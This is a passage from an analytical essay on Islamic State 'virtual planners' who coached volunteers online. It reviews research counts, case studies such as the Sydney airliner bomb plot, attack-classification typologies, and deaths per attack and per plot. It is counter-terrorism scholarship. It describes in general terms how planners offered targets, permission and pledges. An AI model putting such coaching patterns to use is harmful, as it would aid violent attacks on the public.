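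Planners also gave encouragement and permission. Al-Adnani had told his listeners not to ask anybody's advice, but some asked anyway. A New York man wrote to Hussain on behalf of a friend who wanted to know whether he was allowed to die deliberately while attacking the police, and Hussain said he was. Another volunteer, who later attacked an event in Texas, asked an American militant in Somalia to have a dream interpreted. The militant replied that the virgins of paradise were eagerly waiting for the volunteer.

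The practical advice covered targets, dates and weapons, often in fairly general terms. Michael Steinbach, then a senior FBI official, said planners showed people "a menu of targets" and left them to act on their own.

Finally, planners asked for a video or written pledge of allegiance, which the group could publish to show the attack was its own. Hussain and al-Sudani made such similar requests that they might have been using the same script. But volunteers did not always cooperate. An 18-year-old in North Carolina told Hussain he would film a major attack but not his first one, which he saw as just the start of a campaign.

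### The Legion, Kassim and the American count

Much of the coaching in English came from about a dozen people in Raqqa, the Islamic State's capital in Syria. Most were Westerners, and the FBI called them the Legion. Hussain was the best known, and he worked with two other British men, Reyaad Khan and Raphael Hostey. Targeted strikes killed all three in 2015 and 2016. Al-Sudani, who died in April 2016, was not a member but cooperated closely with them.

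Rachid Kassim, a French member of the Islamic State, coached volunteers through a Telegram channel. Researchers have linked him to at least two French attacks that first looked like the work of inspired lone actors. He may also have been behind more than half of the 17 plots that French authorities foiled in 2016. One attack associated with him was the murder of an 85-year-old priest in Normandy that July. The two young killers had reportedly first contacted each other only four days earlier.

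In 2017, Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens of George Washington University used court files and interviews with officials, lawyers and reporters to count cases involving virtual planners in the United States. Of 38 plots and attacks inspired by the Islamic State between March 2014 and March 2017, at least eight, or 21 per cent, involved contact with a virtual planner. Planners also featured in six other cases, some of which concerned travel to join the group, bringing the total to 14 cases involving 19 people in the United States.

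Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens called this outsourcing of terrorism a game changer, but found that planners more often encouraged and facilitated attacks than plotted them directly. Their cases also show that planners had little hold over the people they contacted. In 2014 Hussain and Khan asked a Minnesota man to carry out an attack, and he refused. He later got into trouble with the American authorities for lying about the contact.

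### Mueller's reply

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, replied later in 2017 that the planners had added very little. He examined seven of the eight American plots, leaving out the case of a Pennsylvania man who had mainly run Twitter accounts and passed contacts to would-be travellers. The only people killed in the seven plots were three of the plotters. The North Carolina teenager had murdered an elderly neighbour some months before his arrest, but his motive may have been money, and nobody has shown that a planner was involved.

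Mueller mainly argues that a coach cannot judge or control people he has never met, and that the people who sought coaching were very often "naïve, voluble, incautious, gullible, incapable, and/or troubled". The Rochester man was mentally ill, had no money and had spent most of the previous ten years in prison. He believed he belonged to a cell of four, but the other three were working for the FBI and gave him the $40 he needed for supplies.

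The advice was often bad, too. Hussain helped the Ohio man devise a multi-stage plan ending in a shootout at a police station, although the man had apparently never handled a gun. Other volunteers abandoned the advice when it suited them. A Boston man discussed with Hussain how to kill the organiser of a Muhammad cartoon contest, but grew impatient and decided to attack police officers instead.

The two men who attacked that contest, in Garland, Texas, in May 2015, were better prepared. They had six guns and body armour, and one of them exchanged 109 encrypted messages with a contact abroad on the day of the attack. A traffic officer with a pistol stopped them within 15 seconds, after they had wounded one guard. The FBI could not read the messages. Mueller thinks the messages may have encouraged the men, but they clearly didn't make the attack more effective.

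Contact with a planner also made volunteers easier to catch. Planners and volunteers started as strangers and mostly made contact on open websites that the FBI was also watching. In five of the seven cases, an informant or undercover agent had reached the volunteer as well. The planners believed these people were comrades because their recruits did. In the worst mistake of this kind, al-Sudani arranged for $700 to reach a former national guardsman in Virginia and put him in touch with a supposed supporter in the United States who was an FBI informant. Mueller concludes that al-Sudani's contribution to that plot was negative.

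He adds that the FBI's people had large advantages over the planners, since they knew the area and could turn up in person. Coaching was also dangerous. Four of the most influential planners were dead by the end of 2016, and a fifth was in custody.

Mueller is right about the results, but a count of deaths reflects the FBI's performance as well as the planners'. When an informant joins a plot early, nobody finds out what the volunteer would have done without the informant. Seven plots is also a small sample. The deeper disagreement is over whether encouragement counts as a contribution. Mueller gives planners little credit for it because any propagandist can provide it, whereas Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens treat it as a large part of a planner's work. If a volunteer has a weapon and a target but lacks the nerve, a few approving messages could matter more than any technical help. Still, the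 deadliest American attacks of those years, in San Bernardino and Orlando, are not among the eight plots with a known planner.

### The European count

Planners were more active in Europe. Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, thought it too early to talk of a new paradigm in recruitment, but found that more terrorists were receiving instructions online than before. Of the 38 well-documented plots they listed between 2014 and 1 November 2016 with some link to the Islamic State, 19 involved online instruction. Three of the 19 also included people who had been foreign fighters, so at most 16 depended on messages alone.

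The European and American lists both happen to contain 38 plots, but the two shares are hard to compare. The European list included plots with some link to the group, while the American list included any plot the group had inspired. Selecting plots for their links to the group will produce a higher share that involved contact.

Mueller doubted that the instruction had contributed much in Europe either. The appendix to the European study described some plots as "instructed online" but others only as "possible instruction?". He accepted only one fatal attack, the priest's murder, as a fairly clear case of a coach providing important direction. A planner was only suspected of influencing the man who killed two people at a police officer's home near Paris. The gunman who killed five people in Paris in January 2015 had belonged to a jihadist network that went back to 2003, so he had little need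 of instruction. Most of the deaths in Europe in this period came from two attacks by cells that the Islamic State had trained and sent, and from the truck attack in Nice, where no contact with planners had come to light.

Analysts have interpreted the December 2016 truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market differently. Writing in War on the Rocks, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Madeleine Blackman saw in it many hallmarks of the virtual-planner model. The driver had communicated with Islamic State operatives at least once, and the group released a video of his pledge. But Mueller found no specific information that anyone abroad had helped plan the attack. The communication and the pledge are good evidence that the group could claim the attack, but little evidence of whether the group made it more effective.

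Coached attackers sometimes killed several people. In April 2017 a man who had earlier failed to reach Syria drove a truck into a Stockholm shopping street and killed five. According to Dass, two planners had guided him by messaging app. But Dass finds that 89 per cent of 57 virtually directed Islamic State plots between 2014 and 2020 failed, which leaves about six successes. Most of those used simple means such as knives and vehicles.

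Cragin and Weil (2018), in *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations*, likewise found that coached attacks in Europe and the United States had been less successful than those by foreign fighters. More surprisingly, they also found that coached plots were less likely to kill anyone than plots by self-starters. This doesn't prove that coaching made volunteers less capable, since people who look for a coach may be the ones least able to manage alone, and a planner may push them towards harder targets. But the added risk of detection probably explains part of the difference.

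### When the planner also ships materials

In most plots the planner could only describe what to do, but in 2017 the Islamic State mailed most of a bomb to two brothers in Sydney. *Operation Silves* (Zammit 2020) reconstructs the plot from court records. The planner was probably Basil Hassan, a Danish engineer in Raqqa, although no court has tried him for it. The planner worked with the two men's brother, a Lebanese member of the Islamic State, so he knew from the start that they were committed supporters. They were also older and more careful than most Australian plotters, and the Australian authorities noticed nothing for six months.

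The parcel arrived in April. The brothers did not have the skill to build such a device, but they could finish one under close supervision, and one of them sent photographs so the planners could check his progress. On 15 July they took it to Sydney airport in the luggage of a third brother, who knew nothing about it and was about to board a flight carrying 400 passengers. An airline employee told him he had too much hand luggage. The brother in charge took the device out and let him fly without it.

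He then lied to Hassan, claiming that the traveller had returned the bags on his own initiative. The judge thought he had acted out of self-preservation. Even this planner, with family ties and months of close contact, did not learn what had happened at the most important moment of the plot.

The plot would probably have failed anyway, since airport screening detected a replica of the device every time the police tested it. Mueller cited those tests as further evidence of the planners' incompetence. But he was writing within weeks of the arrests, and he repeated a Lebanese official's claim of a second bomb inside a doll. Zammit finds no support for this claim in the Australian court records.

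Shipping materials to the brothers made up for their lack of skill only with the shipped device. When the planners went back to sending instructions, first for homemade explosives and then for a poison gas, the brothers gave up on the explosives and got the gas wrong. On 26 July a foreign intelligence service alerted Australia, and police arrested the brothers three days later. A court sentenced them to 40 and 36 years in prison.

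This plot was close to the directed end of the scale, because the organisation supplied the weapon and supervised the work. Few planners seem to have copied the method. Raqqa fell that October, and Zammit suspects the plot also reflected Hassan's personal interest in aircraft. Shipping a weapon is also risky for a planner who can't be sure who will receive it. In 2018 a planner in Syria reportedly sent two bombs to a supposed sympathiser in Lebanon who was an intelligence agent.

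### Khorasan Province and recent cases

Coached plots became much rarer after 2016, as planners died and the caliphate shrank. Islamic State Khorasan Province, the group's branch in Afghanistan, has since adopted the method. Dass describes its version as more diffuse, with planners whose real names are often unknown. He cites a count of at least 15 plots abroad, nine of them very advanced. The branch's facilitators seem replaceable. In May 2025 Pakistan arrested a Turkish member who raised money and helped people travel to and from Europe, and supporters' channels soon shared a new address for donations.

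In March 2024 four Tajik men killed more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow. One of them said in an interrogation video that a preacher had approached him on Telegram and offered him money. If that is true, this is the deadliest attack involving a virtual planner, but a statement made in custody is weak evidence. The attackers also seem to have had ties to a network in Dagestan, in southern Russia, where the security services found explosives and other weapons. Two months earlier, bombers had killed around 100 people in Kerman, Iran. One of them had reportedly also made contact with Islamic State on Telegram, but he then trained at a camp in Afghanistan. American intelligence had warned Russia and Iran before the attacks.

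These attacks are therefore poor evidence for what messages alone can achieve. A plot from December 2023 is a better example. Recruiters allegedly found two 16-year-olds in Kyrgyzstan over the internet, and the authorities caught the pair before they could attack.

Australia's experience is similar. The Combating Terrorism Center counts 34 jihadist plots there before the attack at Bondi in December 2025. The plotters received direct instructions from abroad in six of them, including some of the most ambitious. Police have found no evidence that anyone directed the Bondi gunmen, who killed more than twice as many people as all the earlier plots combined. The surviving suspect's prosecution may still produce such evidence.

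In some recent American cases, the FBI has taken the planner's place. ABC News' *An Idaho man gets 18 years in prison* (2026) reports that a man was sentenced in November for attempting to support the Islamic State. The Jerusalem Post's *Idaho ISIS supporter who planned mass jihad event sentenced to 18 years* reports that he had pledged allegiance to the group and told an FBI informant that he wanted to attack every church in his town. Agents arrested him a day before he planned to start. The Jerusalem Post's *Man who plotted attack on alleged IDF soldier pleads guilty* reports that a California man gave $400, two loaded guns and ammunition to a supposed Islamic State contact who was actually an undercover agent.

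Some volunteers now turn from travelling abroad to attacking at home without a planner's help. American prosecutors say that a Minnesota man tried twice in December 2024 to reach the Islamic State in Somalia. After failing both times, he reposted the group's videos urging supporters to kill people in their own countries, and apparently began to consider doing so himself. Police arrested him in February 2025. Other attackers have found help nearby that a planner in Raqqa or Afghanistan could not have given. South China Morning Post's *Man linked to UK synagogue attacker jailed over terror plan* (2026) describes a British man who drove another man on a trip to spy on a military academy. The passenger later killed two people at a Manchester synagogue.

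### What volunteers still lacked

Coaching helped people most when they lacked resolve, permission or ideas, because a planner can supply all three in a message. The effect on resolve is the hardest to establish, since most of these volunteers were already committed when they made contact. Coaching also did not always strengthen resolve. In 2015 someone using one of Hussain's aliases encouraged a French teenager to attack, but the teenager stayed lukewarm, and by March a friend had shelved their plan to attack a military base.

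Planners were much less able to make people competent. The Sydney brothers got as far as they did because the group sent them a nearly finished device, not because it had taught them to build one. Coaching usually made a plot harder to keep secret, because it involved at least one more person who could talk, come under surveillance or trust an informant.

A virtual planner could not guide a volunteer's decisions during an attack, because he was not there. The men behind the murder of a police employee in Sydney in October 2015 had a contact in Syria, who rebuked them afterwards for not attacking a random member of the public and for not filming the murder.

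## How do analysts decide whether an attack was inspired or directed?

The Islamic State's planners coached volunteers through private messages, so outsiders often learned of the planners' role long after an attack that had looked self-started. To label an attack, an analyst needs evidence of contact, such as messages, money transfers, travel to a war zone, a comrade's testimony or the organisation's own files. Police and intelligence agencies hold nearly all of this evidence. Researchers rely on what officials tell reporters in the first days, what prosecutors put in an indictment and what comes out at trial, though there may be no trial if the attacker dies at the scene.

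Analysts can prove contact between an attacker and a group with a single message, but they can never prove there was none, so they often label an attack "inspired" by default when they have found no evidence of contact. *ISIS's Expanding Campaign in Europe* (2017), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, sorts attacks into coordinated, inspired and unknown. The "unknown" category at least separates attacks found to be inspired from those with too little information to classify.

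### Six kinds of link

Analysts who divided jihadist plots into "top-down" and "bottom-up" had coded the same plot in different ways. Hegghammer and Nesser wanted a scheme that different analysts could apply with the same result, so in *Assessing the Islamic State’s Commitment to Attacking the West* they proposed six types of link, each defined by something an outsider could in principle observe.

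| Type | Link between attacker and organisation | Example | Islamic State plots in the West, January 2011 to June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, orders from top leaders and material support | 11 September 2001 | 0 |
| 2 | Training and encouragement from mid-level members | A cell that Belgian police raided in Verviers in January 2015 | 2 |
| 3 | Training, but no instruction to attack in the West | Jewish Museum shooting, Brussels, 2014 | 4 |
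| 4 | Remote contact, with personal instructions to attack | A 14-year-old in Austria whom members reportedly promised $25,000 | 2 |
| 5 | Remote contact without instructions | Fort Hood, 2009 | 5 |
| 6 | Sympathy, with no contact | Copenhagen, 2015 | 17 |

Hegghammer and Nesser gave each plot only one type, the highest that explicit reports supported. They coded a man from Créteil, near Paris, as type 3. He had trained with the Islamic State, come home and told a member in Syria that he was "ready to work", but they did not know whether anyone had replied with instructions. They did not count contact with fellow sympathisers, so they coded the Copenhagen gunman as type 6 even though he had reportedly shared a prison cell with one.

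Types 1 to 3 correspond to directed attacks, type 4 to enabled ones and type 6 to inspired ones. Type 5 is harder to place, because a correspondent who gives no instructions may still give encouragement, and analysts could tell only from the messages. Hegghammer and Nesser used just two groups, counting 8 plots of types 1 to 4 as high involvement by the organisation and 22 of types 5 and 6 as low involvement.

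Hegghammer and Nesser order the types by assuming that training creates a closer tie than messages do, which they admit is not always true. Nobody has shown that the Brussels gunman was following orders, yet he ranks above a volunteer whom a planner coached every day. An instruction from a member also does not prove that the leaders wanted the attack. Hegghammer and Nesser could not tell whether Junaid Hussain's recruiting was the leadership's strategy or the result of his own zeal.

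### The same plot at two dates

On 2 June 2015 police and FBI agents in Boston confronted a man who had dropped a plan to kill the organiser of a cartoon contest. He was carrying a knife, and they shot him dead. When Hegghammer and Nesser published their article that August, they knew of his sympathy for the Islamic State but of no contact with it, and they coded the plot as type 6.

In April 2016 prosecutors issued a new indictment against two of his associates, alleging that Hussain had communicated with him directly and given instructions for killing the organiser. A jury convicted one of the associates in October 2017. Under Hegghammer and Nesser's rules the plot is now type 4, which changes their tally to 9 plots with high involvement and 21 with low. The plot's classification changed only because new information emerged after the summer of 2015.

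They had expected such corrections, warning that the full picture often takes several years to emerge and that their codes were more likely to prove too low than too high. Their account of the Verviers cell mentions a suspected middleman, Abdelhamid Abaaoud. Three months after the article came out, he led the attackers in Paris, so the cell may well have been closer to the group's senior planners than a careful coder could have known.

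A coder also needs to know what the messages said. A Syrian refugee blew himself up in Ansbach, Germany, in July 2016, wounding 15 people. The Irish Times' *Islamic State adds a layer of sophistication in Europe* quotes a chat in which he lost his nerve because of the security around a concert. His planner told him to forget the festival and walk into a restaurant. That instruction makes the attack type 4, whereas his sympathies alone would have made it type 6. Hegghammer and Nesser put the Garland attack at type 5, but a single instruction among the gunman's unread messages would make it type 4.

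### Errors and incentives

Officials have to comment on an attack before they know much about it, and they may have reasons to prefer one explanation. After bombs killed more than 190 people on Madrid's commuter trains in March 2004, three days before an election, the Spanish government insisted that the Basque separatist group ETA was responsible, but the bombers were jihadists. That dispute was about which movement had attacked, but officials can be tempted in the same way when judging how close an attacker was to a group. Missing an attacker who spoke to nobody is less embarrassing for an intelligence agency than missing one who was writing to contacts in Syria. A government that wants support for a war abroad may prefer to conclude that a foreign group directed the attack.

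Hegghammer and Nesser describe two opposing biases in press reports. Too few links to the Islamic State are reported because communications are hidden, and too many because of fear of the group and a preference for the more interesting story. They do not claim to know which bias is larger. Stings also complicate the judgment, because a man may sincerely believe that he is taking orders from the Islamic State, but this belief does not link him to the group. Between 11 and 14 of the 25 North American plots they counted involved undercover operatives, compared with none in Europe or Australia.

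Private motives make an attack even harder to classify. In June 2015 a delivery driver near Lyon beheaded his employer, with whom he had quarrelled, and tried to blow up a gas plant. Hegghammer and Nesser coded this as type 6. A year later Mullins listed it among the attacks that involved online communication with Islamic State members abroad. The driver killed himself in prison before he could stand trial, so no court assessed how much the quarrel and his ideology each contributed to the attack.

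Mullins counted 47 jihadist-inspired attacks in Western countries between January 2012 and 12 June 2016. He marked 11 as "borderline" because the jihadist element was unclear, often due to mental illness or bizarre circumstances. One borderline case was the siege of a Sydney café in December 2014, which Hegghammer and Nesser had included among their type 6 cases.

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 (to 12 June) | Total |
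|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 3 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 12 | 47 |
| Without borderline cases | 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 11 | 36 |

Attacks increase over the period whether or not the borderline cases are included, but including them moves the biggest proportional jump from 2015 to 2014. All five of the borderline cases from 2014 followed al-Adnani's speech that September, and dropping them cuts the number of attacks in the rest of that year from nine to four. The speech therefore seems to have had a much faster effect if the borderline cases are included.

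Dropping the borderline cases also raises the share of attacks with established links to foreign terrorist organisations from 15 to 19 per cent, because none of the seven linked attacks, out of 47 in total, was borderline. It removes six of the ten attackers with a documented history of psychological problems, so an analyst who excludes attackers because they seem ill will find less illness among those who remain.

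Mullins kept the borderline cases without insisting that all of them were terrorism. I think this was better than excluding them, because a broadcast call for attacks reaches unstable people as well as committed ones, and leaving out the borderline cases would hide part of its effect. But readers should be able to see the totals with and without them.

### Why groups claim attacks or stay silent

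A group should know whom it sent, but analysts usually have no claim of responsibility to consult because groups claim only a small minority of attacks. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the share fell from roughly 60 per cent in the 1970s to less than 15 per cent in the 1990s and less than 10 per cent by 2019. A group may stay silent to avoid retaliation, or claim an attack to advertise its strength, especially where several groups are competing for the same supporters.

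*The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) argues that leaders claim an attack when they expect to gain politically from it. Attacks on civilians often reduce support for a group, and Abrahms and Conrad think low-ranking fighters commit many of them against their leaders' wishes. This is a principal-agent problem, in which a leader cannot fully control people whose aims differ from his own. In their worldwide data, groups claimed 16 per cent of attacks on military and government targets and 12 per cent of attacks on civilians. The difference remained after they controlled for the number of deaths, the type of attack and competition between groups. The Afghan Taliban claimed 42 per cent of their attacks on official targets between 2001 and 2011 and 27 per cent of those on civilians.

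These figures show that leaders are less willing to claim attacks that kill civilians, but they don't establish that the fighters disobeyed. A leader who ordered a massacre and then saw the public reaction would have the same reason not to claim it.

Groups also lie about who carried out an attack. Research by Erin Kearns, Brendan Conlon and Joseph Young, which American University (2014) summarises, identifies four ways they do this. A group may claim an attack it did not commit, commit one and blame a rival, blame a rival for somebody else's attack, or commit an attack and say nothing. False claims appeal most to a group whose power is in doubt, because they can make it look more dangerous than it is or prevent a competitor from getting the credit.

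### "Soldier of the Islamic State"

The Islamic State had less reason to avoid claiming attacks, because it had publicly declared Western civilians legitimate targets. *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors* (2019), by an unnamed member of Europol's staff, points out that a group normally recruits an attacker before he attacks. With volunteers, the Islamic State could decide after the attack whether to adopt the attacker as its own.

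The study examined 48 incidents in the West that the group claimed or mentioned between the Brussels bombings of March 2016 and the end of 2018. The group had claimed the Paris and Brussels attacks in formal statements from its leadership. From mid-2016 it relied mainly on its Amaq news agency, which it presented as independent. Amaq typically cited a "security source" and called the attacker a soldier of the Islamic State who had responded to its appeals to target countries in the coalition against it. This wording could describe a man the group had coached for months or one it had just heard about on the news, and it gave the attacker the status he wanted without asserting that anyone had sent him. Europol thought the group deliberately kept this distance from the attacker because it left him responsible for the outcome.

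The Islamic State claimed even incidents with few casualties, and some of the 48 were only evacuations that it presented as thwarted operations. But it said nothing when two 16-year-olds bombed a Sikh temple in Essen, Germany, in April 2016, although prominent members of its presumed German network had apparently encouraged them. In November 2018 Amaq called a man who had stabbed people in Melbourne a fighter of the Islamic State. Days later the group wrote in its own newsletter that it had learned of the attack from the media.

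The Islamic State's worst mistake in claiming attacks was over Las Vegas, where a gunman in a hotel room fired on a concert crowd on 1 October 2017 and killed about 60 people. Within hours the group called him its soldier and said he had converted to Islam months before. The FBI said the same day that it had found no connection to any international terrorist group. In 2019 the FBI's behavioural analysts reported that they could not identify a single clear motive, and no evidence for the Islamic State's claim has appeared since.

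*Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors* suggests that the group claimed the Las Vegas attack because its media officials could no longer check what outside sources told them, rather than out of simple opportunism as it lost territory. It also suggests that communication with those sources largely broke down afterwards. Either way, Essen and Las Vegas show that whether a group claims an attack is weak evidence of whether it had a link to the attacker. A video of the attacker that the group could only have got from him is much stronger evidence, because it proves contact, though perhaps only in the last hours before the attack.

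### New Orleans and Bondi

On 1 January 2025, hours after a driver killed 14 people in New Orleans, an FBI official said the bureau did not believe the driver was solely responsible. The next day the FBI said it believed he had acted alone. He had an Islamic State flag on his truck, and in videos he posted during the drive he said he had joined the group before the summer of 2024. Investigators have not publicly identified any member who dealt with him, and the group did not claim the attack in the days that followed.

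Later in 2025 Iraq's judiciary announced the arrest of an Islamic State official whom it accused of inciting the New Orleans attack. On the public evidence, the attack is type 6. It would stay type 6 if the official only produced propaganda, but would rise to type 5 or 4 if he wrote to the driver.

The father and son accused of the Bondi attack in December 2025 had homemade Islamic State flags in their car. Four days after the attack, Stratfor's *The Islamic State's Enduring Threat to the West* (2025) called them inspired. But they had spent most of November in the southern Philippines, where armed groups loyal to the Islamic State have long operated, and early news reports said they had received military-style training there. If they had trained there, the attack would be at least type 3, and therefore directed. At the end of December, the head of Australia's federal police said there was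 no evidence that they had trained in the Philippines or belonged to a wider cell.

Australia's domestic intelligence agency had also looked into the son in 2019 because of the people he associated with. Under Hegghammer and Nesser's rules, these associates affect the classification only if they were members of the organisation, not just supporters. The Bondi attack is therefore type 6 for now, which is consistent with the group's boast that the men had "answered the call". The father died at the scene. The son's prosecution is the most likely source of evidence that would change this classification. The government also set up a royal commission, which it asked to report by the first anniversary of the attack.

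In both cases, early reports suggested more accomplices or closer ties than investigators later found. Hegghammer and Nesser expected the opposite, but they were describing cautious coders who wait for explicit evidence. Officials and reporters on the first day are under pressure to consider the worst.

### What two major sources record

Each entry in the Global Terrorism Database, which University of Maryland researchers built from press reports, covers one attack. An entry can list several perpetrator groups, mark an attribution as only suspected, and flag attackers with no known affiliation, who often get a generic label such as "jihadi-inspired extremists". The database records claims of responsibility in a separate field, and Abrahms and Conrad stress the difference between claims and attributions. Many attacks in the data are linked to a group that never claimed them, and others were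 claimed by a group that may not have been responsible.

Europol collects reports from member states, which classify cases under their own laws. Its *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) sorts the 45 attacks of 2025 by ideology. It labels 24 of them jihadist, but its main table does not show how many of those attackers had been in touch with an organisation. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, though a lone actor may have been coached.

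The two sources also count different things. Europol includes foiled plots, which made up 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks. The Maryland database leaves out plots that never reached an attempt, so it would exclude most of those 15. Since the police stop many plots with ties to an organisation, the Maryland data will tend to understate organisations' involvement.

Neither source has a simple column for whether an attack was inspired, enabled or directed. A researcher who wants one has to code each case individually, then check the coding again after the trials. Some cases may still not fit. Europol warns that hostile actors now use proxies to commit terrorist offences in Europe, and that the proxies may not know what larger purpose they are serving. Such a person could carry out a directed attack without being able to tell investigators who directed it.

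## Are self-starters as deadly as directed attackers?

Scholars were arguing about this before the Islamic State existed. In 2008 Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, argued in *Leaderless Jihad* that the threat had moved from al-Qaeda's masterminds to many informal local groups who planned their own attacks. He called them "bunches of guys", friends or classmates who radicalised together. If he was right, most future attacks in the West would come from people whom no organisation had trained or sent.

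The terrorism historian Bruce Hoffman attacked the book in Foreign Affairs. In *The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism*, Hoffman (2008) argued that al-Qaeda's leaders had regrouped on the Pakistani side of the Afghan border and would keep planning large attacks from there. He cited an American intelligence assessment from July 2007 that al-Qaeda was the most serious threat to the United States. He also cited the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, who had said in 2006 that she knew of nearly 30 plots, often linked to Pakistan.

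Sageman replied that he had called the unattached groups the main threat but not the only one, and that he too wanted al-Qaeda's core killed or captured. His evidence came largely from trial transcripts in eight countries. Hoffman answered that Sageman had not published his new data, so nobody could check it. Jihadica's *Smackdown! Sageman vs. Hoffman* pointed out that the two men agreed on more than the press suggested, and differed mainly over how strong al-Qaeda's centre was. Years later, Hudson Institute's *How al-Qaeda Works* described the debate as still largely unresolved.

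One reason is that Sageman was mostly talking about where plots came from, while Hoffman was mostly talking about which plots could do the most harm. One kind of attacker can be more dangerous than another because his attacks kill more people, his plots succeed more often, there are more like him, or he gets more of what his movement wants. The kind that is more dangerous in one of these ways can be less dangerous in another.

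Sageman was right about al-Qaeda's role in the origin of plots. In *Understanding the Logic*, Harris-Hogan (2015) examined 71 jihadist plots against targets in the United States, Britain and Australia between 2000 and mid-2012. Al-Qaeda's core directed 60 per cent of the plots up to the end of 2003, but from 2010 onwards 85 per cent were self-started. Hoffman's worry came true later, when a different organisation, the Islamic State, sent teams to Paris and Brussels.

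### Deaths per attack

The contrast is starkest in Mullins's count of 47 attacks, where the seven with established links to a foreign terrorist organisation killed 26.4 people on average and the rest killed about one. He left the Orlando nightclub shooting out of both averages because it happened on the last day of the period he studied and nobody yet knew whether the gunman had had help.

Of the seven linked attacks, only Brussels, with 32 deaths, was close to the mean of 26. The Paris attacks killed 130 people, the *Charlie Hebdo* attack 12, a series of shootings around Toulouse seven, and the attack on the Jewish Museum in Brussels four. Nobody died when passengers overpowered a gunman on a train to Paris, or when a girl stabbed a policeman in Hanover. The median is seven, and without Paris the mean falls to 9.2.

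The mean death toll of the unlinked attacks is just as sensitive to a single case. According to the list in Mullins's appendix, the 39 attacks before Orlando killed 44 people in total, and 24 of them killed nobody. Investigators never found that the Orlando gunman had any contact with the Islamic State, so his attack belongs in this group. He killed 49 people, and including his attack doubles the mean to 2.3 deaths, while the median stays at zero.

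| Cases included | Deaths per linked attack | Deaths per unlinked attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins's averages, without Orlando | 26.4 | 1.1 | 23 |
| With Orlando | 26.4 | 2.3 | 11 |
| Without Paris or Orlando | 9.2 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Without Paris, with Orlando | 9.2 | 2.3 | 4 |

Linked attacks are deadlier in every row of the table, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on how one treats the attacks of two nights. Leaving out Paris gives a better idea of an ordinary linked attack, but it understates the danger, because an attack like Paris is what an organisation hopes for when it sends a team abroad.

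The closing date also affects the comparison. If Mullins had continued for another five weeks, he would have included the Nice attack of 14 July 2016, in which a driver with no known ties to the Islamic State killed 86 people with a truck. The unlinked attackers would then have killed almost as many people as the linked ones, though in about six times as many attacks.

In four of the seven linked cases the attacker struck alone, and those attacks killed 11 people, an average of just under three each. That is close to the average for unlinked attackers once Orlando is included. Teams carried out the other three attacks, which killed 174. Seven cases can't prove much, but they fit the idea that an organisation contributes most when it assembles several armed people, and rather less when it trains or encourages one.

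Hemmingby (2017), in *Exploring the Continuum of Lethality*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. He counted 70 jihadist attacks launched in Western Europe between 1994 and 2016, which killed 555 people. Only 26 killed anyone, and eight of those accounted for 523 of the deaths. Seven of the eight were connected to established networks, and the exception was evidently the Nice attack. None of the other 18 fatal attacks killed more than four people.

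Part of the difference is that lone attackers often weren't trying to kill many people. Hemmingby judged that mass casualties were the aim in 84 per cent of attacks by two or more people, compared with 38 per cent of attacks by one. Lone attackers more often targeted a particular person, or a soldier or police officer. A man who sets out to murder one cartoonist and succeeds still lowers the average death toll for lone attackers.

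### Deaths per plot

All these figures leave out the plots that the police stopped. If organisations produce deadlier attacks but get caught much more often, they may kill no more people for each plot they start. The quantity that captures this is

expected deaths per plot = completion rate × deaths per completed attack

A plot with a 10 per cent chance of killing 50 people and a plot with a 50 per cent chance of killing 10 both have an expected toll of five deaths.

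Hamid and Ariza's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022) covers 439 people involved in 245 jihadist plots in eight Western countries from 2014 to 2020. The attackers completed 93 of the plots, and the authorities thwarted the other 152. Hamid and Ariza sorted the people by whether they had radicalised mostly offline or mostly online, and by whether they acted alone or in a group. Lone actors who had radicalised offline were the most likely to complete an attack. Sixty per cent of them did, compared with 15 per cent of people in groups.

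These percentages count people, so a failed cell of ten men counts ten times. The database's totals allow a rough count by plot instead. It has 163 lone plots, involving 163 people, and 82 group plots, involving 276. If 15 per cent of those 276 people completed an attack, that makes about 41. About 124 people in all completed one, so about 83 of them acted alone. That leaves about ten completed attacks for the groups. Lone actors therefore completed about 51 per cent of their plots, and groups about 12 per cent.

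On either count, lone actors were about four times as likely to get as far as an attack. A completed group attack would therefore have to kill about four times as many people as a completed lone attack for group plots to be as deadly on average. If Mullins's linked and unlinked plots differed in completion by the same factor, linked plots would still be much deadlier in the first three rows of the table above and equally deadly in the last. This is only an illustration, because "linked" and "group" are different categories, and four of Mullins's seven linked attackers acted alone.

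Hamid and Ariza report that people who had radicalised offline were 15 per cent more lethal in groups than alone. This probably means deaths per attacker, since most of their figures count people. It can't mean deaths per attack, because Paris and Brussels alone bring the average for the ten or so completed group attacks above 16. Lone attackers would then have had to kill about 14 people each, and they killed far fewer. With about four attackers in each completed group attack, a group would kill between four and five times as many people as a lone attacker, which roughly cancels the difference in completion rates.

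So there is a casualty gap between attacks that were carried out, but it may largely disappear when we compare all plots, including those that were stopped. A police chief who learns of a group plot should expect it to cause far more casualties than a lone plot if it goes ahead, but should also expect to stop it.

However, lone actors are not the same as self-starters. Of the lone actors with the 60 per cent completion rate, 26 per cent had been foreign fighters and 35 per cent had friends or relatives who were radicalised. About two-thirds were already under surveillance or known to the police. Some of these men had more in common with the Brussels museum gunman than with someone who had watched a few videos.

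The people who radicalised mostly online are probably closer to those who answer broadcast calls, though recruiters coached some of them. Of these 77 people, 9 (12 per cent) completed an attack, compared with 68 of the 238 (29 per cent) who had radicalised offline. The nine killed seven people in total, while the 68 killed 370. Hamid and Ariza say the offline group was three times as successful, but they divide completed cases by thwarted ones rather than by all cases.

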